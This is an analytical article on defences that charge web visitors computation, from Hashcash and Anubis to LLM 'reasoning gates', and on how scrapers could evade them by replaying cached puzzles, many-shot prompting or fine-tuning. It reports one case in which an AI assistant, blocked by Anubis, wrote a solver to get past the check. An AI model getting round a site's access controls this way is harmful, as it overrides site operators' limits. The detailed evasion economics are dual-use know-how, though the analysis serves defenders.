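# Evading compute-cost defences with many-shot prompting and fine-tuning

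## Defences that charge visitors in computation

A compute-cost defence lets a visitor into a website or online service only after the visitor's machine has done some computation. The site sets a challenge, meaning a puzzle or task whose answer the server can check, and serves the page once it receives a correct answer. Site owners aim for an amount of computation that a person opening a few pages will hardly notice but that adds up for a program opening millions.

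Older defences make visitors' computers do arithmetic that any processor can handle. A newer one, the reasoning gate, sets word puzzles that make a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) write at length before it can answer. Word puzzles have patterns that a model can learn, so an attacker might save old challenges and use them to solve new ones with less computation. *Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) proposed such a gate and tested two attacks that use saved challenges, one that shows the model many solved examples and one that trains it further on them.

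### Why sites want to slow automated visitors

Websites usually adopt these defences to deter scraping and denial-of-service attacks. Scraping is the automated copying of pages in bulk, now often for AI training data. A denial-of-service attack floods a server with requests until ordinary users cannot get through. The two can be hard to distinguish, since a careless scraper loads a server much as an attacker would.

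Scrapers put a heavy load on git.kernel.org, the web view of the Linux kernel's source code. Anyone can download the code's whole history in one operation, which takes about 200 seconds of the server's processor time, according to It's FOSS's *AI Crawlers Are Bleeding The Linux Kernel Repo's Compute Power*. Scrapers instead request the 1.48 million recorded changes one page at a time, which takes 280 processor-hours, or roughly 5,000 times as much. Borisov's *Kernel.org Battles AI Crawlers Generating Millions of Daily Requests* reports that the site gets about six million such requests a day and that 14 to 16 of its 90 processor cores do nothing but serve scrapers.

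Charging per visit burdens scrapers more than readers because scrapers open far more pages. If each page requires a challenge that takes two seconds to solve, a reader who opens one page waits two seconds, while a scraper that opens a million needs two million seconds, about 23 days on one machine. To deter the scraper, the computation only has to cost more than the pages are worth to it. But this reasoning relies on two assumptions that haven't held up well: that each challenge is as burdensome for the scraper as for the reader, and that the scraper has to solve a new one for every page.

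### Proof-of-work, from junk mail to Anubis

The classic defence of this kind is proof-of-work. It relies on a hash function, a procedure that turns any text into a number of fixed length. The same text always gives the same number, but nobody knows how to predict the number without computing it.

The server sends the visitor's browser a string of characters. The browser appends a number to the string, hashes the result and checks whether the hash begins with enough zeros. If it doesn't, the browser tries other numbers in sequence until one works. It then sends that number to the server, which appends it to the original string and computes a single hash to check for the zeros.

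If the server requires *d* leading zeros in hexadecimal (base 16), each attempt succeeds with probability 1/16^*d*. The visitor therefore needs 16^*d* attempts on average, while the server needs only one computation to check the answer. The average is 65,536 attempts when *d* is 4, about a million when *d* is 5 and nearly 17 million when *d* is 6.

A visitor who has stored ten thousand solved proof-of-work challenges is no faster at solving a new one, because the new string's hashes have no usable relation to the old ones. A stored answer helps only if the server repeats the string and accepts the same answer twice. Proof-of-work has other weaknesses, but visitors can't get faster by learning from past challenges. A defence that uses word puzzles instead of hashes loses that protection.

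Requiring computation from visitors began as an idea for email. In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (1992), Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that a sender should have to compute a moderately hard function for each message, which would take far more computation for a bulk mailer than for an ordinary correspondent. Adam Back's Hashcash (1997) used a hash search to produce a stamp tied to the recipient's address and the date. The sender attached the stamp to the message, and the recipient's software checked it with one hash.

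Anubis brought the method to web pages. Xe Iaso wrote it after Amazon's crawler overloaded a personal server, and released it in January 2025. Iaso lists Hashcash as an inspiration, according to the encyclopedia entry *Anubis (software)*. Free-software projects in particular adopted it. After about a week of using it at kernel.org, the administrator Konstantin Ryabitsev, posting as monsieuricon, wrote that it had cut the load "dramatically" and was his most effective measure against crawlers.

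### How well Anubis holds in 2026

In *Anubis*, the security researcher Tavis Ormandy questioned early on whether the challenge required enough computing. He estimated that about six minutes of computing would be enough to pass it at every site then running the software.

In July 2026, Anubis blocked an AI assistant that Farid Zakaria had asked to read a kernel mailing-list thread (Zakaria, 2026, *Who does Anubis actually stop?*). The assistant then wrote a command-line program that solves the challenge. Zakaria roughly estimates that compiled code of this kind tries 50 million hashes a second, compared with half a million for JavaScript in a browser. Difficulty 5 therefore takes the browser about two seconds and the program about 20 milliseconds, which would reduce the 23 days in the earlier example to under six hours.

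Even that figure is based on a fresh challenge for every page. Anubis gives each visitor who passes a cookie, which is a small record that the browser sends with later requests, so a scraper that keeps its cookie can solve one challenge and load many pages. Human visitors cannot share the work among themselves in this way, which is why Zakaria calls the scheme a "regressive tax". He estimates that visitors worldwide would lose about 230 person-years annually if they solved ten million challenges a day at two seconds each. The number of challenges is assumed, so the total is only a rough indication of scale.

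Iaso had conceded part of this in January, in an interview with Josh Bressers (2026), host of a podcast on open-source security. Iaso had at first thought that the proof-of-work itself provided the security, but had come to think that almost any barrier makes low-effort scrapers give up. Most of them do not run JavaScript, so they cannot get past the challenge page. Some run a full browser, but these tend not to save cookies, so they face a new challenge on every page. On this account, Anubis works largely because scrapers are crude, so its early successes are weak evidence that requiring computation deters anyone, since most scrapers never attempt the challenge.

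The record at kernel.org fits that reading. In a later post, Ryabitsev-Prime (Ryabitsev's display name on the site's social network) reported that bots were solving difficulty 5, and that Anubis, with some analysis of the requests, weeded out about 45% of all requests. Borisov gives a figure of two-thirds, but only for the pages of individual changes. By either count, the defence still removes a large share of the traffic. Even so, the site spends more processor time on scrapers than on all legitimate access, according to Ryabitsev, whom Simon Willison (2026) quoted in September. The reported figures imply that rendering one page takes the server about 0.7 seconds of processor time. A compiled solver would use a thirtieth of that to get in, and could then request many pages.

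Raising the difficulty does not help much, because it affects slow devices first. According to Ryabitsev-Prime, at difficulty 6 the site becomes usable only to "extremely patient people". The Hacker News commenter semiquaver reported a wait of about 180 seconds on a recent iPhone at that setting, and concluded that no setting could inconvenience bots and still leave mobile users a working site. Another commenter replied that the problem is the speed gap between browser code and compiled code, and that if the two ran within a factor of ten of each other, bulk visitors would still do far more computation in total than individuals. This seems right, but it does not address the reusable cookie.

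In *It took a year to ship WebAssembly in Anubis*, Iaso announced an optional challenge meant to counter solvers written by AI. It uses argon2id, a hash function that needs a good deal of memory for each attempt as well as processor time. Graphics chips and other specialised hardware gain less on such a function because adding memory is harder than adding arithmetic units. Iaso, who wrote Anubis, expects the challenge to stop people from asking AI systems for fast solvers. However, it only makes each hash harder to compute, so a patient scraper can still get through.

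### CAPTCHAs, rate limits and identity checks

A CAPTCHA sets a task, such as picking out street signs in photographs, that its designers believe people can do and programs cannot. A compute-cost defence can let a program through without harm, provided the program has done the required computation. Ormandy points out that Anubis reverses the CAPTCHA, since its task is easy for a computer but impossible for a person to do by hand. Once programs can reliably solve a CAPTCHA, the site can no longer use it to distinguish them from people, whereas a compute-cost defence weakens gradually as the cost of computing a solution falls.

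A rate limit caps the number of requests from one source, usually a network address, in a given time. Someone with enough addresses can stay under every cap. Krebs on Security (2025) described how the operators of Aisuru, a network of hijacked household devices, had begun renting out hundreds of thousands of them as relays, which helped AI-related scrapers pass for ordinary home users. It's FOSS recounts that Ryabitsev's bans on single addresses protected Kernel.org until the bots spread over whole blocks of addresses. He then banned whole networks, which worked until the bots came from millions of home and mobile addresses. A computational challenge requires work whoever the visitor is, so extra addresses alone don't reduce the work per challenge, though hijacked machines can supply free computation.

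An identity check verifies who the visitor is, through an account or a signed proof from the visitor's device. Such checks can be strong, but operators of public sites generally want to serve strangers, and sites that require accounts are vulnerable to Sybil attacks, in which one party registers under many names. Kumar and colleagues present their own computational defence as an addition to identity checks. They also do not want to block all programs, since many automated visitors act for real users.

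### Why language-model agents changed the problem

A web agent is a program in which a language model reads pages, decides what to do next and acts through a browser or another interface. Kumar and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that general-purpose models that take images as well as text now solve types of CAPTCHA they were never trained on. Models trained to solve CAPTCHAs can handle the common types. CAPTCHAs are therefore much less effective against the visitors that sites most want to slow.

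Proof-of-work has a different flaw here. The expensive part of an agent is its language model, but a few lines of ordinary code can do the hashing without it. Kumar and colleagues mark proof-of-work down for its weakness against shortcuts, because an attacker with graphics chips or a network of hijacked machines can solve the challenges easily. They also object that some agents cannot run the required software. Zakaria's episode strengthens the first objection and weakens the second, because his assistant spent tokens only once, to write a solver that then needed no language model.

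Their remedy is to use challenges that no short program can solve and that force the model itself to generate a lot of text. The defender then has to consider how much text a solution requires, and whether an attacker can get the model to answer with less text or to answer correctly more often.

Some defences use up a visitor's computation without offering access in return. A site can plant text that sends an agent's model into long, useless reasoning, which would suit a defender facing an automated scam operation it does not want to admit. Kumar and colleagues discuss such overthinking attacks mainly as a danger to the defender, whose server would be exposed if it used a language model to judge answers. The sensible response for a scam operation that meets such text is to recognise it and leave, since no answer would gain admission. Practice on old challenges might help an attacker get past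 a reasoning gate, which admits visitors who answer correctly.

### The machine-learning terms, with one example

A toy challenge might ask for the first letters of the capital of Egypt, the largest river in South America and the capital of Japan. The answer is CAT, from Cairo, Amazon and Tokyo. An attacker could save 100 such challenges with their answers.

A language model handles text in tokens, each about a word or part of one. The text it receives is the prompt, which here contains the challenge and any instructions that come with it. Companies that sell access to models commonly charge by the token, and charge more for the output tokens that the model generates than for the tokens it reads. A reasoning model is trained to work through a problem in writing before it answers. It may generate hundreds of output tokens before it gives an answer as short as CAT, and those tokens make up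 most of what the attacker pays for.

A model's response to a prompt depends on its weights, the numbers set during training. The attacker can leave the weights unchanged and put 80 of the solved challenges in the prompt, before one that the model has not seen. If the model learns from the examples to find each name and take its first letter, this is called in-context learning. Researchers call the method many-shot prompting when the prompt contains tens to thousands of examples. The longer prompt costs the attacker more money each time it is sent, so shorter or more accurate answers must save enough to cover the added cost.

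To fine-tune the model, the attacker trains it on the 80 challenges and their saved answers, adjusting its weights a little at a time so that it becomes more likely to produce those answers. This training takes computation once, and afterwards the prompt can be short again.

The 80 challenges are the training set, and the 20 that the attacker held back are the test set. Only the test set shows whether the model has learned anything useful. A fine-tuned model that returns CAT for the Cairo challenge may have learned the rule about first letters, or it may have memorised that one answer. Memorising CAT would not help it with a challenge about the capitals of Peru, Norway and Greece, where the correct answer is LOA, from Lima, Oslo and Athens.

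## Reasoning gates: puzzles that cost a language model tokens

The challenge about Egypt, South America and Japan is a small version of the puzzles in a reasoning gate. Kumar and colleagues encode a word as a list of clues, one per letter, and the visitor's language model has to answer them to spell out the word.

### Requirements, and the puzzles that fail them

Kumar and colleagues began with a list of requirements in four groups:

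- Asymmetry: the defender can make a challenge and check an answer cheaply, while solving it is expensive.
- Scalability: software can produce a large and varied supply of challenges, and the live server does little work for each visitor.
- Robustness: the attacker has no shortcut, such as a ready-made solver or cheap human labour, and checking answers doesn't expose the server to new attacks.
- Compatibility: the defender can adjust the difficulty, and agents that handle only text can take part.

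Proof-of-work is not robust because ordinary code can solve it, and logic puzzles have the same flaw. A program can generate thousands of them and check the answers instantly, but off-the-shelf solvers can also solve them by searching through the combinations the rules allow.

Coding problems make a model write a lot, but the defender has to collect and alter working code to produce them. To check an answer, the server must run an untrusted program in an isolated environment, which is slow and gives attackers a new target. Models may also have memorised the solutions.

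Advanced mathematics and science questions are harder to solve, but experts have to write them by hand, and grading them often requires a detailed marking scheme. The pool is therefore small and fixed, so an attacker can memorise it or fine-tune a model on it. Any set of puzzles that an attacker can collect has the same weakness, including the one Kumar's team later built, unless the puzzles differ enough that learning some of them helps little with the rest.

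The team also considered stories that test comprehension, such as murder mysteries in which the model must name the culprit. Language models can write these in bulk. But in earlier work, strong and weak models scored about equally on them, so a defender would struggle to control the difficulty.

### A word hidden in clues

Their approach adapts the rebus, a puzzle in which pictures stand for parts of a word, by replacing the pictures with written clues from different fields. One of their easy examples has five clues and the solution "isles". The answers below are the ones that fit.

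| Field | What the clue asks for | Answer | Letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | The ancient epic about the siege of Troy | Iliad | I |
| Social science | The layering of social classes | Stratification | S |
| Mathematics | The simplest figure, a straight unbroken path | Line | L |
| Social science | The immersive research method of anthropologists | Ethnography | E |
| Social science | The discipline that studies human society | Sociology | S |

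No single clue is hard, but some have more than one reasonable answer. A model might answer the fourth clue with "fieldwork" and get ISLFS. Since the solution must be an English word, the model can detect the error and recheck the clues.

The team's instructions to the models that solve the puzzles contain a longer example of this, perhaps by accident. The sample response answers seven clues with Python, edema, *c* (the symbol for the speed of light), knee, acceleration, graph and equation. The initials spell PECKAGE, but the intended word is evidently PACKAGE. The mistake is in the second clue, which asks for a condition in which fluid builds up in the body's tissues. Edema fits that description, but a model that notices the misspelling can look for a similar condition beginning with A and find anasarca, the medical term for swelling throughout the body.

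Kumar and colleagues suggest that reasoning models do better on these puzzles because they can catch such errors and backtrack. Rechecking clues would also explain some of the tokens they use. But the sample response submits PECKAGE without correcting it, and the gate would mark it wrong. Because the example is part of the instructions, it may have encouraged some models to submit non-words, which would make the gate look slightly harder than it is.

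The English-word rule also lets the solver guess the end of a word from its first letters. Harder puzzles use longer and rarer words, such as "majordomos" at medium difficulty and "interverting" at hard. A model that has worked out M, A, J, O, R, D and O hardly needs the last three clues, so the number of tokens it uses need not rise in proportion to the word's length.

### Filling the challenge bank

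The defender makes the puzzles in advance, so that visitors don't have to wait for a model to write them. This takes two steps.

Step A produces a small set of example puzzles at known levels of difficulty. A generator model writes a puzzle and a panel of models tries to solve it. In the experiments, the generator was o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, and the panel was o3-mini, the stronger o3, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without the long reasoning stage. Each level has a target group of models that should be able to solve its puzzles. For easy puzzles the group is the whole panel, and for hard puzzles it is only the strongest models. The system keeps a puzzle as an example if the target group solves it and the other models fail. If too many models succeed, the system prompts the generator to make the next puzzle harder, and if the target group fails, to make it easier. The generator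 also receives its earlier puzzles, and the loop continues until each level has enough examples.

Step B fills the challenge bank. For each puzzle, the system randomly draws words and fields of knowledge, such as classics, entomology and environmental toxicology, from long lists. The defender then uses many-shot prompting, giving a generator these words and fields along with the Step A examples. A checking model confirms that each puzzle has a solution before it enters the bank.

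The random draw matters because language models tend to repeat certain words and topics, and an attacker who had learned which ones would have an advantage. The generators mostly kept to the lists, inventing only 4 of more than 4,000 words and 2 of nearly 2,000 fields. Kumar and colleagues put the rate at about 0.01%, but their counts give about 0.1%, which is still low. These counts don't measure how much the clues vary, and two puzzles with different words can still use the same clue for the letter E.

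Puzzle quality depends heavily on which model generates the puzzles. Out of every 100 puzzles, GPT-4o produced 46 that had no solution, o3-mini produced 4 and o3 produced none. A defender who uses a weak generator to save money therefore has to discard almost half of its puzzles and relies heavily on the checking model to find them. Any unsolvable puzzles it misses penalise honest agents as much as scrapers. The stronger generators also wrote puzzles that better distinguished strong solvers from weak ones.

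### The access rule

When an agent asks for access, the server draws a puzzle of the chosen difficulty from the bank, sends it, and compares the reply with the stored solution. It repeats this *T*_num times and grants access if at least *T*_min of the answers are correct. Since each solution is a single word, the server can store a hash of it and check a reply with very little computation.

If a model answers each puzzle correctly with probability *p*, and its successes are independent of one another, its chance of getting in is the sum of

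C(*T*_num, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*T*_num − *k*)

for every *k* from *T*_min to *T*_num, where C(*T*_num, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* answers are right. Suppose the server requires three correct answers out of five. On puzzles of mixed difficulty, o3 got 61% right and GPT-4o 37%, so o3 would get in about 70% of the time and GPT-4o about 27%. The rule turns a moderate gap in accuracy into a larger gap in access, and a small gain in accuracy can be worth more to an attacker than it first appears.

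A site can show the puzzles on a web page, as it would a CAPTCHA, or send them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for language models to connect to outside services. Through MCP, the server can issue a pass that lasts for the rest of the session. Like Anubis's cookie, this pass could let a client load many pages without solving more puzzles, so a defender would have to limit how many pages each pass covers.

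People without an agent would skip the gate by logging in or through device verification.

### What the puzzles cost to make and to solve

Kumar and colleagues measured the asymmetry by comparing the number of output tokens a generator used to write a puzzle with the number a solver used to reach the correct answer. They took the puzzles from the hardest set to see the largest effect they could get.

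Among reasoning models, the open model DeepSeek R1 used the most tokens, about 46,000 per correct answer, while o3-mini used about 4,900 to write each puzzle. The team reports a solving-to-writing ratio of 9.2 for R1 and an average of 6.4 for reasoning models. For models without a reasoning stage, the team generated puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which used about 430 tokens per puzzle with its reasoning capped at 100. Google's open model Gemma needed 2,800 tokens to solve one, a ratio of 6.6, and the average for this group was 5.2.

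The charts on Kumar and colleagues' project page are labelled "Generation Tokens Till Correct", which suggests that the solver's total includes its failed attempts. On the mixed set, R1 used only about 5,000 tokens per puzzle and got 37% right. A typical attempt therefore takes the attacker roughly as many tokens as o3-mini uses to write one hard puzzle, and most of the 9.2-fold gap probably comes from repeated attempts.

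Their figures for the Step A examples point the same way. Accuracy falls steeply as difficulty rises, but the number of tokens barely changes.

| Model | Easy: correct | Easy: tokens | Medium: correct | Medium: tokens | Hard: correct | Hard: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.0% | 480 | 22.2% | 460 | 0.0% | 320 |
| o3-mini | 84.0% | 6,250 | 77.8% | 6,410 | 0.0% | 6,760 |
| o3 | 87.5% | 4,430 | 88.9% | 6,740 | 30.1% | 5,760 |

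Accuracy falls with difficulty partly because Step A sorts puzzles by which of these same three models can solve them. This selection rule nearly guarantees the two zeros in the hard column. The puzzles made in bulk in Step B are better evidence. Accuracy on them also fell with difficulty, and o3 was the most accurate model at every level except easy, where o3-mini solved one more puzzle.

If hard puzzles use many tokens mainly because models fail at them, a model that solves them at the first attempt would use far fewer than 46,000. These tests used models from 2025, so the 9.2 figure probably overstates the gap for newer ones. Some of the extra token use would remain, since reasoning models averaged 4,400 tokens on the mixed puzzles, compared with 500 to 700 on three existing tests of story comprehension.

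The ratio also counts tokens rather than money. The team chose tokens because prices reflect sellers' commercial strategies as well as the cost of computing. That is a fair reason, but a token from a small open model may cost an attacker much less than a token from the defender's generator. The defender's side of the ratio includes only the generator and leaves out the checking model and the discarded puzzles. However, a defender can spread the cost of making a puzzle by serving it to many visitors, at the risk that attackers will collect it.

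### Ten people against the agents

An attacker might avoid paying for tokens by hiring people to solve the puzzles, as happens with CAPTCHAs. To test this, Kumar and colleagues compared ten people, working without a language model, against agents running o3-mini and o3.

| Solver | Granted access | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| People without the internet | 2 of 10 | 11 min 30 s |
| People with the internet | 6 of 10 | 11 min |
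| o3-mini through a web page | 10 of 10 | 2 min 35 s |
| o3 through a web page | 10 of 10 | 4 min 50 s |
| o3-mini through MCP | 10 of 10 | 30 s |
| o3 through MCP | 10 of 10 | 17 s |

The team concludes that hired solvers are unlikely to get past the gate within a fixed time. The sample was only ten people, but a worker who needs eleven minutes and often fails is a poor substitute for a program that needs seconds. A real worker would probably paste the puzzle into a chatbot, and someone would still have to pay for the tokens.

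The gate stopped none of the agents in the trial, and it delayed o3, working through MCP, by only 17 seconds. Whether it deters scrapers therefore depends almost entirely on what the tokens cost. At an assumed price of two dollars per million output tokens, R1's 46,000 tokens would cost about nine cents. That is expensive for scraping one ordinary web page but cheap for creating an account to use for fraud.

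### Limits that the designers concede

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that generating the puzzles costs more than they would like, and that small sites would struggle to pay for it. They expect large firms, such as language model vendors, to maintain banks of challenges and offer them as a service. A few companies would then control a defence that many sites share, and one of them might also sell tokens to those sites' visitors.

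The gate increases energy use on both sides. The team suggests that future puzzles might do useful computation, but does not design one. They have not studied how difficulty affects delays for different kinds of users, and they warn that a site could misuse the gates to shut out harmless automation. They call their test of adaptive attackers preliminary and leave open the question of how the gates would perform against attackers with large resources.

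The published challenge bank lets other researchers check the results. A live site would need to generate its own bank, since anyone can download the answers to the published one.

### Next-Gen CAPTCHAs, which make agents fail

In *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) also claim to put attackers at an economic disadvantage, but they use puzzles that people find easy and agents nearly always fail. Their system has 27 types of interactive puzzle, such as dragging moving pieces into a jigsaw or counting circles that are visible only because they move against a noisy background. Code can generate unlimited puzzles for 25 of the types. The team kept a type only if Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved less than 30% of a pilot set and people solved more than 90%.

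People with a computing background solved 98.8% of the final puzzles, in 31 seconds on average. The best agent, running OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, solved 5.9% and cost $3,122. Liu and colleagues conclude that automated attacks are "financially ruinous" whatever the attacker's budget.

Their figures don't support such a broad claim. They ran the two slowest models on 135 puzzles and the others on the full 519, so the total bills are not directly comparable. We can calculate how many puzzles each model solved from the published pass rates for each type, then divide its bill by that number to get the cost per solved puzzle.

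| Model | Puzzles tried | Solved | Total bill | Cost per puzzle solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 135 | 8 | $3,122.30 | $390 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 135 | 4 | $224.00 | $56 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 519 | 6 | $50.10 | $8.35 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 519 | 5 | $28.30 | $5.66 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 519 | 6 | $26.60 | $4.43 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 519 | 14 | $6.50 | $0.46 |

A sensible attacker would use Gemini 3 Flash and pay about 46 cents per success, nearly all of it spent on failed attempts. *COGNITION* (2025), an analysis of CAPTCHA solving by models that take both images and text, estimates an expected cost of under ten cents for the types these models have broken, and ten to a hundred times more for six hard types. Next-Gen puzzles are therefore several times as expensive to solve as a broken CAPTCHA, which would deter only some attackers. The low pass rate also produces many failed attempts,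 so a site that limits retries could be much better protected than the 46-cent cost suggests.

The figure also depends on what the attacker knows. Liu and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash one hint per puzzle type, written by a stronger model from the system's code. The overall pass rate doubled from 3.2% to 6.4%, and they describe the puzzles as robust to this kind of attack. But almost all of the gain came from one type, in which the visitor clicks on red dots as they appear. Its pass rate rose from 15% to 100%. If a site let visitors swap one puzzle for another, an attacker could keep asking for red dots, and each success might cost little more than a single attempt, which averaged just over a cent for this model.

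The puzzles are also harder for the public than the 98.8% implies. Eight people without a computing background solved 85.2% of them, and the one participant in their eighties solved 66.7%. A reasoning gate avoids this burden but requires an identity check.

Much of the measured cost of both defences comes from failed attempts. Once agents learn to handle the moving pictures, they will need only one short attempt to solve a Next-Gen puzzle. A model that never failed a rebus would still have to work through the clues, though practice might teach it to do so in fewer tokens.

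In *Perceptual Gaps*, Chong (2026) hopes to combine the two approaches with puzzles that stay expensive even after models learn to solve them. The main candidate is text in large letters made of keyboard characters. The best model tested read 0.16% of these correctly. Chong expects that fine-tuning would eventually teach models to read the letters, but argues that the cost of running a capable model would still deter bots. The paper gives no figure for that cost, and most of the models tested produced their wrong answers within six seconds.

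## What an adaptive attacker knows and what cached challenges are worth

How much a scraper's operator gains from saved puzzles depends on what else the operator knows about the gate. A static attacker uses the same method against every defence, such as giving each puzzle to a language model with no preparation. An adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and changes its method accordingly. For example, an operator would already be adapting if they knew that every rebus spells an English word and told the model to reject any other answer.

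### The attacker that the designers assumed

Kumar and colleagues assume an attacker who runs one or more agents, each with at least a language model, to overload a site or scrape it in bulk. The attacker knows the overall design of the gate but can't interfere with how the defender makes the puzzles. The attacker also doesn't know the random seeds, which are the starting numbers software uses to generate its random choices.

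The seeds need to stay secret because an attacker with both the seeds and the word list could reproduce the defender's random draws and get a short list of likely solutions before reading a clue.

*Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026), which tests commercial bot defences, assumes an attacker who is out for money and can repeat trials within a fixed budget. The attacker has no privileged access to the server and no control over how it checks visitors. The same limits make sense for a reasoning gate, where a scraper sees only what any other visitor sees.

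Cryptographers have long assumed that the enemy knows the design. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy obtains everything except the key. In a reasoning gate, the seeds and the stored solutions correspond to the key.

Machine-learning researchers came to a similar view after many defences failed. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen published defences for image classifiers, although the designers had tested them with adaptive attacks. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that many defences did well against a fixed set of attacks but failed when the attacks changed slightly. Those attacks were instructions hidden in material such as emails, which is a different problem from solving puzzles. But here too, a designer's own test, even an adaptive one,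 can only show that attackers will do at least that well.

Shi and colleagues also tune each attack on invented examples and then judge it by its success on data that wasn't used for tuning. Similarly, an attacker who practises on old puzzles has to succeed on new ones.

### Replaying a stored answer

A cached challenge is one that the attacker has already seen and stored, with or without its correct answer. If the same challenge comes back, the attacker can submit the stored answer using almost no tokens. This is called replay, and it works only on exact repeats. The attacker can also learn from cached challenges to get better at new ones.

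The value of replay depends on how often puzzles repeat. Suppose the challenge bank holds *N* puzzles and the server picks one at random each time, with every puzzle equally likely. Kumar and colleagues' access procedure draws at random in this way, and no step in it removes a puzzle after use. Whichever puzzle comes next, each earlier draw had a chance of 1 − 1/*N* of being a different one. If the attacker has already drawn *n* puzzles, the chance that all of them were different from the next one is (1 − 1/*N*)^*n*. The chance of a repeat is therefore

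1 − (1 − 1/*N*)^*n*

The table applies this to a bank of 100,000 puzzles. The last column shows how often an attacker using only replay would get at least three of five answers right, assuming it has the correct answer to every puzzle it has stored.

| Puzzles drawn so far | Chance that the next is a repeat | Chance of access by replay alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.001% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 0.7% |
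| 100,000 | 63% | 74% |
| 230,000 | 90% | 99% |

An attacker who replays cached answers would normally also run a model on the puzzles they don't recognise. With GPT-4o, the attacker's accuracy would rise from 37% to 43% after 10,000 draws, about twice the gain from many-shot prompting in Kumar and colleagues' test. Repeats would come sooner if the site kept to one level of difficulty. If the 100,000 puzzles were split equally among three levels, the chance of a repeat after 10,000 draws at one level would be 26%.

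Collecting puzzles needn't cost much either, because an attacker who only wants to collect them can submit any word and wait for the next. Kumar and colleagues argue that an attacker can't save money by answering wrongly on purpose, because the server would then deny access, but that is true only for an attacker who wants to get in.

Google's image reCAPTCHA had this weakness. It showed visitors nine pictures and asked them to pick those that matched a sample. In *I Am Robot*, Sivakorn, Polakis and Keromytis (2016) downloaded 700 of these challenges and found six pairs that were identical down to the order of the pictures. Both challenges in each pair appeared within two hours, on different websites. They concluded that Google was drawing from a fairly small pool and replacing it from time to time. If the pool had never changed, six matches among the 244,650 possible pairs would suggest that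 it held about 41,000 challenges. Since it did change, the pool at any one time was probably smaller.

Individual pictures repeated more often than whole challenges, and one appeared as the sample in 92 of the 700 challenges. Sivakorn and colleagues labelled 3,000 pictures by hand and ran their solver on 2,235 live challenges, of which it passed 70.8%. It had passed 66.6% in an earlier simulation, and the team attributes at least part of the difference to repetition. The stored labels covered 1,515 sample pictures but only 385 of the roughly 20,000 candidates, so the solver still relied mostly on general image-recognition software.

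### What it costs a site to avoid repeats

Sivakorn and colleagues advised Google to enlarge its pool of challenges and retire each one once a visitor had seen it, even if the visitor answered it wrong. Kumar and colleagues similarly aim for a gate with billions of different puzzles, so that every request can get its own.

This is expensive when a language model writes the puzzles. At o3-mini's rate of about 4,900 output tokens per puzzle, a bank of 100,000 takes 490 million tokens, which cost $980 at the price assumed earlier of $2 per million. A billion puzzles would cost nearly $10 million.

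Kernel.org gets six million scraper requests a day, which would quickly use up a bank of cached puzzles. Generating a fresh puzzle for every request would cost the site about $59,000 a day in tokens. A bank of 100,000 puzzles would cost $980 once, but the site would serve each puzzle about 60 times a day. A scraper that made 100,000 of the six million requests would see 63% of the bank in a day.

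Using each puzzle only once would also remove most of the computational asymmetry, since one attempt at a puzzle takes a reasoning model about as many tokens as writing one. If puzzles were retired as soon as they are shown, a visitor could use up the bank by requesting puzzles and leaving.

A compromise is to replace the bank once each puzzle has been sent out ten times on average, which reduces the tokens needed for writing puzzles to 490 per use. By then, an attacker making 1% of the requests would have seen about 9.5% of the bank, and one making half of them would have seen over 99%. Reuse therefore protects the site least against the largest scrapers, which its operators most want to slow down. An attacker who spread requests over many addresses could still pool the puzzles collected.

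### Where the correct answers come from

A cached puzzle is of little use for replay without its solution, which the server doesn't supply. In Kumar and colleagues' procedure, the server checks every answer but reports only at the end whether it grants access. A visitor who gets in under the three-out-of-five rule learns that at least three answers were right, but not which ones.

GPT-4o solves 37% of the mixed puzzles. If its successes are independent, about 65% of its answers in successful sessions would be correct, compared with 27% in failed ones. An attacker who kept only the answers from successful sessions would have a much more accurate collection than one who kept everything, though about a third of it would still be wrong.

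If the attacker instead stores every answer its model gives, replaying them saves tokens on repeated challenges but doesn't improve accuracy. If the model is right 37% of the time, its stored answers will be too.

The attacker could pay for a stronger model to solve the puzzles. At o3's average of 4,500 tokens per mixed puzzle, labelling 1,000 of them would cost about $9 at the same assumed price, and around 390 labels would be wrong. Without the server's help, the attacker can catch errors such as PECKAGE, which isn't a word, but not a wrong answer that is a word of the right length.

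Buying answers from people doesn't guarantee good labels either. Sivakorn and colleagues sent their 700 reCAPTCHA challenges to Decaptcher, a commercial solving service, and got exactly the right set of pictures for 258. Google's own verdicts were also unreliable as labels, because Google accepted some answers with one wrong picture. Google stopped accepting such answers after the team reported its findings.

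The easiest source of correct answers is the bank that Kumar and colleagues published. An attacker can't usefully replay its solutions against a site that has its own bank, but can still learn from them. The attacker can also run the team's published scripts to make more puzzles with solutions. At o3-mini's rate, 1,000 of these would cost about $10, and about 40 would be unsolvable unless a checking model removed them. Having o3 label 1,000 collected puzzles would cost about the same but produce far more errors.

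### What old and new puzzles have in common

A new challenge is one that the attacker has neither stored nor trained on. In a reasoning gate it still has a lot in common with the cached ones:

- The format and the rules are the same.
- The clues are in a similar style, modelled on the same few examples.
- One model may have written the whole bank, with its own habits of phrasing and its own favourite facts.
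- The solutions come from one word list and the subjects from one list of fields.

Knowing the format probably helps least, since each puzzle includes its own rules. Knowing the word list could help much more. Suppose the list held 4,000 words, about as many as Kumar and colleagues counted when they checked whether their generators kept to the list. By the same formula as before, an attacker with 10,000 solved puzzles would have seen the solution to about 92% of new ones, even though only 9.5% of draws from the bank of 100,000 would be exact repeats. The clues would be different, but the word's length and three or four letters would often be enough to identify it in the list, so the attacker could skip the remaining clues.

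A defender can easily counter this by using a longer list. With 100,000 words, the attacker would have seen the solution to only 9.5% of new puzzles. But a list that long includes many obscure words, and honest agents would find it harder to check their answers. The team's sample prompt already includes "enosis" and "zogan".

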